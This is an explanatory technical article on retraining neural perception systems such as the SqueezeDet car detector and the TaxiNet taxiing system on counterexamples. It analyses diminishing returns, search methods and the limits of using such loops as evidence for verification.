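# Diminishing returns from retraining neural perception on counterexamples, and what they mean for verification

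## What the retraining loop is and what verification asks of it

A neural perception system takes raw sensor data, such as a camera image, and returns a description of the scene, such as where the cars are or how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a runway. Engineers train these systems on labelled examples instead of writing rules for them, and the trained system nearly always gets some inputs wrong. One common remedy is a retraining loop, in which engineers search for inputs that the system gets wrong, add them to the training data, retrain, and search again. Early passes tend to find failures quickly and fix many of them, but later passes tend to take longer to find the next failure and to improve accuracy less.

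Evidence that a system has improved can be strong even when almost no evidence supports a claim about how safe it is. A system whose failures have become hard to find may have few left and be close to safe, but the difficulty of finding them does not establish this.

### A car detector without a definition of "car"

SqueezeDet is a neural network, built for autonomous driving, that finds cars in camera images. It outputs rectangles called bounding boxes, each with a category and a confidence score. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) ran it through several cycles of the retraining loop.

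Proving a program correct requires a precise statement of what it should do. For a sorting program, the statement is short because the output only has to contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. For a car detector, it would have to define which of all possible arrays of pixel values show a car, and where. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) calls writing such a definition for each type of road user "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Part of the difficulty is the number of possible images. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) points out that a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels holds 1.8 million values with 256 levels each, so there are 256^1,800,000 possible images.

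Nobody has a rule that picks out the images with cars in them. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) gives a similar example from lane-keeping, where there is no practical way to write "road strongly bends to the right" as a constraint on pixels. The lack of such a rule is probably the main difficulty, rather than the number of possible images, since a sorting program also has endless possible inputs.

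Partial specifications exist. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues suggest requiring that a car/no-car answer stay the same when an object in the image moves or changes size. They also note that the whole vehicle is much easier to specify than its perception system. While moving, the vehicle must keep more than some minimum distance from every other object. Neither requirement determines whether a given image contains a car. Developers mostly rely on labelled data for that, and the data then serves as the only specification.

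Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues avoid the problem by generating images from known settings. Their image generator takes 14 settings, which cover the road background, the number of cars (one to three), their positions, and the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour of the picture. It pastes the cars onto the road at the given positions, so the correct boxes follow from the settings and nobody has to draw them. The parameters from which a generator or simulator builds test inputs make up the *input space*.

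Dreossi and colleagues call an image in that space misclassified if the detector's precision or recall on it is below 0.75. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars that the network found. A predicted box counts as a match if the area it shares with the true box is more than half the area the two cover together. With at most three cars in an image, missing one always makes the image misclassified, because recall drops to two thirds or lower. A detector that finds all three cars but also reports one that isn't there has a precision of exactly 0.75 and passes, though someone might argue that it should fail.

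A *counterexample* is an input that meets the stated conditions and makes the system violate its specification. Here, those conditions cover only pictures made by the generator, so a photograph of a real street falls outside them.

### The loop, step by step

1. Fix the input space and the rule that makes an output a failure.
2. Run a *searcher* over the input space. The searcher is whatever procedure chooses the test inputs: random sampling, an optimiser that heads for inputs where the network does badly, or people trying to trick it.
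3. Label the counterexamples. A generator does this for free, while real photographs need a human annotator.
4. Add some of the counterexamples to the training data and hold the rest back for testing.
5. Retrain the network on the enlarged set.
6. Evaluate the new network on ordinary test images and on the held-back counterexamples, including those from earlier passes.
7. Return to step 2 with the new network.

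One pass of search, augmentation, retraining and evaluation is a *round*.

The loop applies to aircraft as well as cars. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) carried out one full pass on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from a wing-mounted camera and uses the estimate to steer. In most of their tests, the simulated plane failed if it did not come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. They then sorted the counterexamples into *failure modes*, groups with a common cause. TaxiNet had several, including errors where another runway crossed its own and errors caused by the plane's own shadow in the image on clear afternoons. To check that the shadow was the cause, they switched off shadows in the simulator, and the afternoon fluctuations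 disappeared.

The evaluation in step 6 can mislead in two ways. First, more training data often helps a network whatever the data is, so an improvement after retraining does not show that the counterexamples caused it. The retrained network can be compared with a *random-data control*, which is a model retrained on the same number of fresh random examples. Second, testing only on the newest failures will miss any *regression*, which is an input or condition that the network handled correctly before retraining and handles wrongly after it.

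### Finding a failure, estimating a rate, proving there is none

Let M be the input space and F the set of all counterexamples to the current network. F is unknown, and people often use the word "verification" for three different ways of learning about it.

- Falsification looks for a member of F. One is enough.
- Statistical evaluation estimates how much probability F carries, P(m ∈ F), when inputs m come from a stated distribution. This probability is the *failure rate*.
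- Formal verification tries to prove that F is empty, or that F has no members in some stated part of M.

Falsification and statistical evaluation correspond to tasks that Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, for systems that interact with an environment over time. They add a task in between, finding the most likely failure, and do not cover formal verification. Falsification and statistical evaluation can treat the network as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. A formal verifier in the classic sense needs a mathematical model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. It returns either a yes, sometimes with a proof, or a no with a counterexample.

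A failure rate means little unless we know the distribution of inputs it was measured on. For safety, the relevant distribution is usually the *operating distribution*, which is how often the deployed system will meet different inputs. A generator that draws brightness uniformly from its range produces a different mix of images from a camera on a motorway, so the failure rate on generated images can be much higher or much lower than the rate on the road.

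Results from a directed search are even easier to misread. If an optimiser runs 1,000 tests and 300 fail, the *yield*, counterexamples found per test run, is 30%. This does not estimate how often the system fails on the road, because the optimiser searched for failures. Yield estimates a failure rate only when the search draws its tests at random from the distribution of interest. Directed search can also give a poor survey of failures. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe one, and leave the rest of the failure space unexplored. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) therefore starts from the task of estimating failure probability, on the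 grounds that a method which maps where failures lie and how probable they are will also find individual failures.

A search that finds no failures does not show that none exist. Even in the most favourable case, independent random tests, a system with true failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand and n is 1,000, that probability is about 37%. More tests reduce it, and the formula can be rearranged to give an upper bound on p, but this is statistical evaluation and holds only for the distribution that supplied the tests. There is no such formula for an optimiser that finds nothing, because the failures may be gone or the optimiser may not have searched near them.

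Corso and colleagues write that black-box testing can need a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples to prove that failures are absent, although confidence grows with each further sample. They also describe a looser standard, under which a system counts as safe once "adequate exploration" has found no failure. But finding no failure doesn't show that the exploration was adequate. A single counterexample refutes the claim that a system never fails, while no finite number of passed tests over a continuous input space can establish it without some further assumption about how the network behaves between the tested points.

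### Two ancestries

In object detection, the retraining loop goes back at least to 1994, when Sung and Poggio introduced hard-negative mining. A detector has to judge a huge number of image regions, and those without an object can outnumber those with one by a hundred to one. Most of the empty regions are easy and teach the detector little. *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard solution, which is to train on the positives and a random subset of the negatives, run the detector over all the negatives, add the false alarms to the training set and train again. The process repeats "several times until satisfaction", and the paper reports a clear gain for faces. This method finds only false alarms in existing images, whereas a generator can make new images and catch missed objects too. Hard-negative mining focuses training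 on the examples that help, but it does not prove that the resulting detector is correct.

The retraining loop also derives from counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a method for building programs automatically. A learner produces a candidate program, a verifier looks for an input on which the candidate violates the specification, and the learner uses that input to produce a better candidate. Suppose the program must return the larger of two numbers, x and y. The first candidate returns x, and the verifier finds that this is wrong for x = 1, y = 2. The second returns y, which is wrong for x = 2, y = 1. The third compares the two numbers and returns the larger. The verifier reasons over all pairs at once, so when it accepts this candidate, the program is guaranteed to meet the specification.

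Dreossi and colleagues present their retraining loop as an instance of CEGIS, with the network as the program. The comparison is fair except in two respects.

The first is the learner. Jha and Seshia (2015) explain in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* that synthesis aims at exact learning, in which the program must agree with every example so far, so a counterexample rules out the faulty candidate for good. Machine learning aims at a low average error and tolerates some mistakes, so a retrained network may still fail on an image that engineers added to its training data. Retraining also shifts weights that affect every input, which is why a few hundred counterexamples can fix errors on thousands of similar images that nobody tested, and also why regressions happen. In the car-detector run, one second-round model had lower precision on held-back first-round counterexamples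 than the model before it.

The second is the verifier. Jha and Seshia distinguish a *correctness query*, which returns either a yes or a counterexample, from a *counterexample query*, which returns a counterexample if the procedure can find one and otherwise returns nothing. Only the first can end the loop with a program known to be right. Their definition of CEGIS allows the weaker query, so the retraining loop does qualify, but as the version without the guarantee. (Even a perfect verifier does not ensure that the loop ever ends when the class of candidate programs is infinite.)

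Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry expect formal verification of AI-based systems to be undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm settles every case. One must therefore either narrow the problem or settle for incomplete methods such as falsification. Corso and colleagues judged in 2020 that networks with millions of parameters were generally too large for the tools that work on small ones. Tools can improve, so that judgement should not carry much weight by itself. The missing definition of "car" is a more lasting obstacle to complete verification of perception, because even a verifier of unlimited power would need someone to state what it should prove.

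### Meaningful parameters and pixel perturbations

One property of an image classifier is easy to state without defining a car: a tiny change to the pixels should not change the answer. Attacks on this property are well known. The fast gradient sign method takes an image x and computes

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL),

where L is the network's error on x and ε is a small number. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the error grows, and the method moves every value by ε in that direction. The result often looks unchanged to a person, yet the network may misclassify it.

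Counterexamples in the retraining loop usually come from changes to parameters that have a meaning in the application, such as position, light or weather. The literature calls these counterexamples *semantic*. Fremont and colleagues stress that a shadow at three in the afternoon could easily arise in the real world, unlike a pixel-level attack. A semantic search explores a different space from a pixel-level attack, but it can use the same algorithm. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019) tests SqueezeDet with an iterated version of the gradient sign method, applied to the translation, rotation and shape of objects in a rendered scene instead of to pixels.

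The easiest property to state for formal verification is that every image within ε of a given image gets the same label. This is a complete mathematical statement, which makes it a natural target for proof. But moving a car one metre to the left changes many pixels by far more than any small ε, so the proof does not cover failures caused by such a move, which are closer to the ones people worry about.

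Semantic search has limits too, because it can only find failures that its parameters can express. Researchers testing TaxiNet varied six parameters: the plane's position and heading (three numbers), cloud type, rain and time of day. None of these could put a second aircraft on the runway, so the search could not have found a failure caused by one. Not every semantic counterexample matters, either. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia show two misclassified pictures from an emergency-braking study. In one, the car is too far away to be a hazard, while in the other it is close and slightly on the wrong side of the road.

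### Accuracy and search cost

Each round produces two measurements, accuracy and *search effort*. Accuracy is measured on ordinary test images and on held-back counterexamples, and it can rise on one set while falling on the other. Search effort is the number of tests, machine hours or human hours spent per new counterexample. If every test takes the same effort, search effort counted in tests is one divided by the yield.

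Someone who has to approve the system wants a third quantity, the *residual failure rate*, which is the failure rate that remains after the last round, preferably under the operating distribution. It would go into a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The loop does not produce this number by itself, and search time is not a reliable substitute for it. Dreossi and colleagues come close to using it as one when they call the growing difficulty of finding counterexamples "an informal, empirical measure of increasing assurance". Their run used random sampling, where a longer search for each counterexample points to a lower failure rate over the generator's pictures, provided that the time per test stays the same. With an optimiser, a longer search may only mean that retraining has fixed the failures in the regions the optimiser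 tends to search.

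## A worked run: four cycles on a car detector

The 2018 SqueezeDet experiment is probably the clearest published measurement of diminishing returns in the retraining loop, because Dreossi and colleagues recorded both accuracy and search time over several rounds. They asked whether the detector would overfit the counterexamples, how its accuracy depends on the number added, and whether the loop reaches a saturation point, where they could no longer generate counterexamples for the model. They completed three rounds and gave up during the search in the fourth.

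### The detector and its pictures

Wu, Wan and colleagues (2016) designed SqueezeDet to be small and fast enough to run on a computer inside a car. The network needs only one pass over an image.

The image generator has a library of 35 road backgrounds, such as deserts, forests and freeways, and 36 car models. Of the generator's 14 settings, one selects the background, three select the car models, six place the cars and four control the look of the picture. A person draws a trapezoid on each background to mark the part of the road where cars may stand. To keep the cars a believable size, the person also enters the right scale for a car at the trapezoid's near and far edges, and the software calculates the sizes in between.

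Dreossi and colleagues generated 1,500 random pictures for training and 750 for testing, using the same 35 backgrounds for both. That is about 43 training pictures per background. The ordinary test therefore does not measure how well the detector works on roads that were not in the training pictures.

On this test the original model had a precision of 0.9847 and a recall of 0.9843. Both are averages over pictures: Dreossi and colleagues computed precision and recall for each picture and took the mean. (Detection benchmarks usually use "average precision" for something else, the area under a precision-recall curve.)

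### How a round worked

Dreossi and colleagues began each round with a uniform random search for counterexamples, in which every point in the input space was equally likely to be sampled. They used half of the counterexamples for training and held back the other half for testing. From the training half, they added 120, 255, 525 or 750 pictures, equal to 8, 17, 35 and 50% of the original training set. They trained a separate model with each amount for 65 epochs (passes through the training data), then searched for counterexamples to the best of the four. Counterexamples from earlier rounds stayed in the training set, so the chosen model's training set grew from 1,500 pictures to 1,755 and then 2,505.

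They describe the chosen model as the one with the highest average precision and recall, but don't name the test set. In round one, the 17% model won by a small margin. In round two, they chose the 50% model, which had the lowest combined score of the four on ordinary test pictures and the highest on the held-back counterexamples, so those counterexamples probably influenced the choice. If so, the chosen model's scores on them are slightly inflated, since the best of four noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck.

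### Search time

The time spent searching for counterexamples roughly doubled with each cycle. The search took about 6 hours for the original model, about 14 for the chosen round-one model, and about 26 for the chosen round-two model. In the fourth cycle, the researchers stopped the search after more than 50 hours.

Dreossi and colleagues do not report how many counterexamples they collected per cycle, so the search time per counterexample is hard to work out. For the original model, they give an average of 30 seconds per counterexample with random search. At that rate, six hours would produce about 720. But the 50% model needed 750 counterexamples for training, and if they held back an equal number for testing, the total would be 1,500, which would take twelve and a half hours. They may have held back fewer, or the search may have run faster than average. If the cycles collected very different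 numbers, the doubling does not mean that each counterexample took twice as long to find.

A second pair of figures is also hard to reconcile. In a separate test, random search found 103 counterexamples in 10,000 pictures, or about 1%. A picture is a counterexample if the detector misses any car in it, so only counterexamples can lower the average recall below 1. A recall of 0.9843 therefore means that at least 1.6% of the ordinary test pictures were counterexamples, and considerably more if the detector usually found some of the cars in them. This discrepancy matters for anyone converting the experiment's search times into failure rates.

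### Accuracy on ordinary pictures

The table gives the precision and recall that Dreossi and colleagues report for all 13 models, rounded to three decimals, with precision first. Set 1 holds counterexamples to the original model, Set 2 counterexamples to the chosen round-one model, and Set 3 counterexamples to the chosen round-two model. All the sets contain only held-back pictures.

| Model | Ordinary test | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
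|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.985 / 0.984 | 0.696 / 0.798 | | |
| Round 1, 8% | 0.984 / 0.986 | 0.763 / 0.871 | | |
| Round 1, 17% (chosen) | 0.988 / 0.991 | 0.820 / 0.922 | 0.592 / 0.841 | |
| Round 1, 35% | 0.984 / 0.991 | 0.823 / 0.911 | | |
| Round 1, 50% | 0.987 / 0.991 | 0.800 / 0.915 | | |
| Round 2, 8% | 0.995 / 0.996 | 0.729 / 0.869 | 0.716 / 0.861 | |
| Round 2, 17% | 0.995 / 0.995 | 0.742 / 0.842 | 0.729 / 0.863 | |
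| Round 2, 35% | 0.993 / 0.996 | 0.773 / 0.872 | 0.757 / 0.876 | |
| Round 2, 50% (chosen) | 0.990 / 0.994 | 0.865 / 0.934 | 0.822 / 0.919 | 0.531 / 0.702 |
| Round 3, 8% | 0.989 / 0.997 | 0.711 / 0.857 | 0.773 / 0.899 | 0.758 / 0.886 |
| Round 3, 17% (best) | 0.997 / 0.997 | 0.838 / 0.912 | 0.810 / 0.904 | 0.879 / 0.947 |
| Round 3, 35% | 0.983 / 0.994 | 0.727 / 0.806 | 0.809 / 0.882 | 0.770 / 0.848 |
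| Round 3, 50% | 0.991 / 0.996 | 0.751 / 0.881 | 0.789 / 0.957 | 0.790 / 0.917 |

Recall on the ordinary test shows diminishing returns most clearly. It was 0.9843 for the original model, 0.9905 and 0.9942 for the models chosen in rounds one and two, and 0.9970 for the best round-three model. These gains of 0.62, 0.37 and 0.28 percentage points took 6, 14 and 26 hours of search. Recall therefore rose by about 0.10 points per hour of search in round one and about 0.01 in round three.

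The returns did not diminish when measured as a share of the remaining shortfall from perfect recall. That shortfall fell from 1.57% to 0.95%, 0.58% and then 0.30%, so the three rounds removed 39%, 39% and 48% of what remained. Returns per hour of search still diminished, but someone who cares about how often the detector misses a car could reasonably consider round three as productive as round one.

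Precision rose less regularly across the same four models, from 0.9847 to 0.9882, 0.9900 and 0.9965, with the largest gain in the last round. Dreossi and colleagues write that accuracy on the ordinary test set does not decrease. That holds for the recall of all 12 retrained models, but three of them have slightly lower precision than the original model. The largest drop is 0.0018, which could easily be chance.

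By round three, recall on the ordinary test set was 0.9970 over 750 pictures, equivalent to missing every car in just over two of them (0.003 × 750 = 2.25). A fourth round had little room to raise this score, even if it greatly improved the detector.

Gains also shrank in *RePair* (2026), a much more recent loop for image-text retrieval, in which a model must find the caption for a picture or the picture for a caption. Each iteration collects the current model's failures and generates new training examples around them. Over two iterations, the share of pictures for which the model ranked a correct caption first rose from 62.64% to 63.02% and then to 63.11%. *RePair* attributes the smaller gain to the remaining errors becoming "rarer and harder". The second iteration also added fewer training examples for finding captions, about 4,200 compared with 11,100, which may account for part of the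 difference. But the gain per thousand added examples fell too, from about 0.034 percentage points to 0.021.

### Accuracy on counterexamples

The current detector scored poorly on each new set of counterexamples. The original model had a precision of 0.70 on Set 1, the chosen round-one model 0.59 on Set 2, and the chosen round-two model 0.53 on Set 3. Low scores are inevitable because the search keeps only pictures on which precision or recall is below 0.75, so they don't measure how common the failures are.

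The downward trend is more informative. Later counterexamples took longer to find but were no milder, and the detector's precision on them was lower. Missing a car lowers a picture's recall by at least a third, so an average recall of 0.84 on Set 2 means the detector missed a car in fewer than half of those pictures. The others failed only because it reported cars that weren't there. On Set 3, average recall dropped to 0.70, so missed cars were a larger part of the problem.

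Dreossi and colleagues looked for patterns in the original model's counterexamples. The three most common backgrounds were a narrow bridge in a forest, an indoor car park and a city centre, all full of detail that leads to false alarms. The most common car models were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, which they note have unusual designs. They do not give a similar breakdown for later rounds, so we don't know whether the detector kept failing on the same backgrounds and cars.

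They also did not report the original model's scores on Sets 2 and 3. A picture in Set 3 could be an old failure that survived two rounds of retraining, or a new one that retraining caused. The first fits the idea that the loop fixes the easy failures and leaves the hard ones. The second would mean that the loop was causing some of the failures it then had to fix. Running the original model on a few hundred existing pictures would have distinguished the old failures from the new ones.

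Retraining helped with the newest failures. In every round, all four new models did better on the latest set than the model the search had targeted. The largest improvement was on Set 3, where precision rose from 0.5308 to 0.8791 and recall from 0.7017 to 0.9473.

Some of this improvement would probably have happened without any counterexamples. The search picked the pictures in Set 3 because one particular model failed on them. Training the same network again on the same data, from a different random start, would give a model with slightly different mistakes, and it would probably do better on Set 3 too. A random-data control would show how much of the improvement came from the counterexamples, but Dreossi and colleagues did not include one in the loop. (They did compare a single round of counterexamples with ordinary augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing pictures.)

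### Older failures

Progress on older counterexamples was less steady. The chosen round-two model had a precision of 0.8645 and a recall of 0.9339 on Set 1, and all four round-three models scored lower on both. Three of the four round-two models also did worse on Set 1 than the chosen round-one model. The earlier counterexamples were still in the training set, so discarded data cannot explain these regressions.

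The comparison with the chosen round-two model is slightly biased against round three, because the chosen model was the best of four. Averaging over all four models in each round removes this bias. On Set 1, mean precision then falls from 0.80 in round one to 0.78 in round two and 0.76 in round three, and mean recall falls from 0.90 to 0.88 and 0.86. This looks like gradual forgetting, although every retrained model still beats the original on Set 1. On Set 2, however, mean precision rises from 0.76 to 0.80 between rounds two and three, and mean recall rises from 0.88 to 0.91, so the evidence for forgetting is mixed.

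Someone deploying one of these models would probably choose between the selected round-two model and the best round-three model. The round-three model is better on ordinary pictures and much better on Set 3, but it loses about three points of precision on Set 1 and one on Set 2. This seems a good trade unless the Set 1 failures are the dangerous ones. Precision and recall don't measure this, because a missed car in the distance counts the same as one directly ahead.

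### "Increasing assurance"

Dreossi and colleagues see "increasing assurance" in the growing difficulty of finding counterexamples, a modest claim that they call informal. They do not derive a failure rate from the search times or say how long a search would have to be before anyone could rely on the detector. The trend does support somewhat more confidence in the detector, but only on the generator's pictures.

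A detector can score well on test pictures while the vehicle that uses it still crashes. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi and colleagues tested retraining in a driving simulator, where an emergency braking system used a small network to recognise a cow on the road. The network was 95% accurate on its test pictures, but the car still hit the obstacle in some combinations of position, orientation and colour. They added misclassified pictures to the training set and trained two new versions with different loss functions. Both reached about 92% on validation pictures, and with both the car still hit the obstacle in an adversarial configuration. It hit more slowly than before, because the retrained networks recognised the obstacle earlier and the car braked sooner. The accuracy figures alone would not have shown that the collisions continued or that the impact was slower.

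The SqueezeDet experiment leaves several things open:

- All results come from one generator with 35 backgrounds. With a richer library, the search might have kept finding failures at a steady rate for much longer.
- The loop used only random search. Other search methods found counterexamples at different rates in separate tests, so a different searcher might have finished the fourth cycle quickly.
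- Every picture was synthetic. Dreossi and colleagues chose this deliberately so that training pictures, test pictures and counterexamples would come from the same source, and they left photographs of real roads to future work.
- They averaged the scores over five experiments but did not report the spread. There are hints that it is large. The original model's precision is 0.6957 on Set 1 but 0.6169 on another set of counterexamples that came from the same kind of random search. In round three, precision on Set 3 is 0.76 with 120 added pictures, 0.88 with 255 and 0.77 with 525. It is hard to see why 255 pictures should work so much better than either fewer or more, so chance may be responsible for part of the difference. This also means that the experiment gives no clear answer about how many counterexamples to add.
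- Nobody knows how the fourth cycle would have ended. Dreossi and colleagues do not report how many counterexamples they had found after 50 hours. The search may have been close to finishing, or it may have found almost nothing, so the experiment did not establish whether a saturation point exists.
- *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a software toolkit from the same line of research, includes the augmentation scheme and tests it on SqueezeDet again. For results it refers back to the 2018 experiment, so it does not provide an independent check of the search times.

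## Specifying failures and searching for them

The search times in the SqueezeDet experiment, from 6 hours to more than 50, depended on how Dreossi and colleagues had decided, before the first round, to define a failure and to search for one. With a different definition of failure or a different search method, the same detector could look much easier or harder to break.

### A missed car or a collision

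A component-level failure is a wrong output from the network, such as a missed car. A system-level failure is bad behaviour by the whole vehicle, such as a collision. Many component-level failures are harmless. If a braking system misses a parked car in one frame and detects it in the next, it brakes a fraction of a second late, which usually makes no difference.

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, worked out how to narrow a search to the errors that could matter. Their example is an emergency braking system that uses an image classifier to detect obstacles and must keep a minimum distance from them. They first simulate the system with an imaginary classifier that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. Let U⁺ be the starting speeds and distances from which the car stays safe with the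 perfect classifier, and U⁻ those from which it stays safe even with the useless one. Misclassifications can cause a violation only in the *region of uncertainty*,

U⁺ \ U⁻,

which is everything in U⁺ that is not also in U⁻. Elsewhere, the car either stays safe without any help from the classifier or gets too close even with perfect perception. The searcher then generates only pictures of obstacles at distances in this region, and a full simulation checks whether the misclassified ones lead to a violation.

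Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet at system level from the start. In over 4,000 random runs, the plane met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway in 9.1% of runs. To find which component caused the failures, they replaced the network's estimates with the plane's true position and heading and repeated the failing runs. The plane then always met the requirement, which indicated that the network had caused the failures, not the steering controller.

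System-level testing has drawbacks too. Each TaxiNet test simulated 30 seconds of taxiing, whereas a SqueezeDet test needs only one picture. The set of counterexamples also depends on the controller, so a better controller can make failures rarer even if the network stays the same.

### Scoring how close a test came to failure

When nearly every test passes, pass/fail results give an optimiser almost nothing to work with. Temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on how a system behaves over time, provides a finer measure. Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was that the plane always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. If d(t) is the plane's offset at time t, the *robustness value* of a run is

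ρ = min over t of (1.5 − |d(t)|).

The score is positive when the plane stays inside the limit and negative when it goes outside. A run with a maximum offset of 0.1 metres scores 1.4, one with 1.1 metres scores 0.4, and one with 4 metres scores −2.5. The first two runs pass, but the second came closer to failing, so an optimiser can try similar conditions next.

In most of the tests, the plane could start up to 8 metres off the centreline, so it had ten seconds to correct its course. The score then uses the most favourable moment s in those ten seconds from which to start checking:

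ρ = max over s ≤ 10 of [min over t ≥ s of (1.5 − |d(t)|)].

Where another runway crossed the plane's own, the score fell to about −30, meaning the plane strayed more than 30 metres from the centreline.

Robustness values only help the search if they change gradually on the way to a failure. Precision and recall, which decide whether SqueezeDet fails on a picture, would make poor robustness values. In a picture with two cars, recall can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so a car the detector barely found counts the same as one it found easily. The detector's confidence scores would probably be a better guide. Units can also distort the search. When a specification has several requirements that must all hold, its robustness is the smallest of their separate values, so an offset in metres can override an angle in degrees just because its numbers are smaller.

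### Random and evenly spread tests

Uniform random sampling needs no score, but its points cluster and leave gaps by chance. A *low-discrepancy sequence* fills the space more evenly. Discrepancy is the largest difference, over all boxes in the space, between a box's share of the points and its share of the volume.

The Halton sequence is a common example. To get the i-th point in one dimension, write i in a prime base, reverse the digits and put them after the radix point. In base 2, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 10, 11 and 100, which become 0.1, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.001, or 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. Each new point lands in a gap left by the earlier ones. A second dimension uses base 3, a third base 5, and so on. With 14 dimensions, as in the SqueezeDet generator, the last base is 43, and the first 42 values in that dimension rise in order from 1/43 to 42/43, so the sequence needs many more points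 to cover the space evenly.

Spreading test inputs evenly can reveal small regions of failure. Dreossi and colleagues used a related method, lattice sampling, to choose 1,000 test pictures of a car on a desert road, varying the car's position and the brightness. They found a picture that the Inception-v3 classifier misclassified, surrounded by pictures it classified correctly. AlexNet, an older classifier, mostly failed when the car was in the middle of the road instead of in a lane, which suggests that its training data included too few such pictures.

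### Cross-entropy sampling and error tables

Cross-entropy sampling uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. It draws a batch of tests from a probability distribution, keeps those that came closest to failure, fits the distribution to them and draws again. If the distribution is normal, fitting it means setting its mean and variance to those of the kept tests. After several batches, most tests fall where the system does badly.

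For SqueezeDet, this method found more severe failures than random sampling. The original model had a precision of 0.37 and a recall of 0.49 on the cross-entropy counterexamples, compared with 0.62 and 0.74 on the random ones.

However, the search can keep returning near-duplicate failures. After about 1,200 runs on a retrained TaxiNet, the cross-entropy sampler put about 79% of its probability on starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, 16% on those between 1,200 and 1,400 metres, and 5% on the first 200 metres. The network performed worst in these places, so the method worked as intended. But the other 1,400 metres of the test area got only about 1%, so the sampler would be slow to find a new failure there.

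An *error table* lists the counterexamples found so far, with columns for properties such as background, car model, position and brightness. For unordered properties, such as car model, Dreossi and colleagues look for combinations that occur often. In one set of 500 counterexamples, a white car driving away on a forest road, with the other cars facing the camera, appeared 13 times. They can then generate more pictures of this kind. The method requires some counterexamples to start with and favours the kinds of failure they already represent.

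For ordered properties, such as brightness, they use principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the counterexamples vary most. These results are harder to interpret. In one analysis, the first car's sideways position had a high value (0.74), and they concluded that the detector was sensitive to it. In another, position again had the highest value (0.77), but they concluded that the detector was more sensitive to changes in the image than to where the cars stood. The second reading makes more sense, since failures that occur at widely varying positions do not seem to depend much on position. Confirming it would still require comparing the counterexamples with the tests that passed, because a property that varies widely in all the tests will also vary widely among the failures.

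### Yield and time on the same detector

Dreossi and colleagues compared four search methods on the original SqueezeDet model, with 10,000 tests each, and reported the average time per counterexample for three of them. The last column is that time multiplied by the yield.

| Searcher | Counterexamples per 10,000 tests | Seconds per counterexample | Implied seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 103 | 30 | 0.31 |
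| Halton | 287 | 92 | 2.64 |
| Random with diversity constraint | 96 | 55 | 0.53 |
| Error-table guided | 329 | not reported | |

They give neither figure for cross-entropy sampling.

Halton sampling had almost three times the yield of random sampling but took three times as long to find each counterexample. Both can be true only if a Halton test took more than eight times as long as a random one, which is hard to believe, since computing a Halton point takes almost no time and both methods used the same image generator and detector. Dreossi and colleagues attribute the longer times to more diverse counterexamples taking more iterations to find, but Halton sampling's higher yield means it needed fewer iterations per counterexample.

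The times appear to come from a different experiment, which collected 1,500 counterexamples with each method. If every test took 0.31 seconds, finding a Halton counterexample every 92 seconds would mean a yield of about 0.34%, not 2.87%. Perhaps the yield fell sharply over the longer run, or the runs used different hardware. The paper doesn't give enough information to tell.

The Halton yield is also odd because Halton and random sampling both aim to cover the same space uniformly, so with enough tests they should find the same share of failures. The random count of 103 would typically vary by only about 10 by chance. Either 10,000 Halton points were too few to cover 14 dimensions evenly, or something else differed between the two runs.

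The diversity constraint made little difference to the yield. It requires counterexamples to be at least 0.5 apart. The distance between two pictures is 1 for each difference in background or car model, plus the ordinary distance between the remaining settings, so any two pictures with different backgrounds or car models satisfy the constraint. It only removes near-copies, which random sampling rarely produces, so the difference between 96 and 103 is probably chance.

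### Adaptive stress testing

The searchers so far choose the conditions at the start of a test. *Adaptive stress testing* chooses a disturbance at every step and looks for the most likely sequence that makes the system fail. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from rewards, and gives these rewards for a state s and a disturbance a:

- 0 when the system has failed;
- log p(a) at each step before the run ends, where p(a) is the likelihood of the disturbance;
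- −α − β · Dist(s) if the run ends without a failure, where Dist(s) measures how far the system was from failing.

The logarithms sum to the log of the product of the likelihoods, so among failing sequences the most likely one gets the highest total. Because the constants α and β are very large, finding any failure takes priority over finding a likely one.

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied this to a simulated Cessna. A small network steered the plane along a taxiway using one 8-by-16-pixel greyscale camera image per second. In 400 ordinary random runs, the plane was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

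Choosing 128 pixel changes at every step would make the search space enormous. The change in each pixel was therefore limited to δ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the verification tool Marabou found the pattern within that limit that changed the steering most. The searcher only had to choose how far and in which direction to push the steering. With two actions, it could choose the strongest push to the left or to the right.

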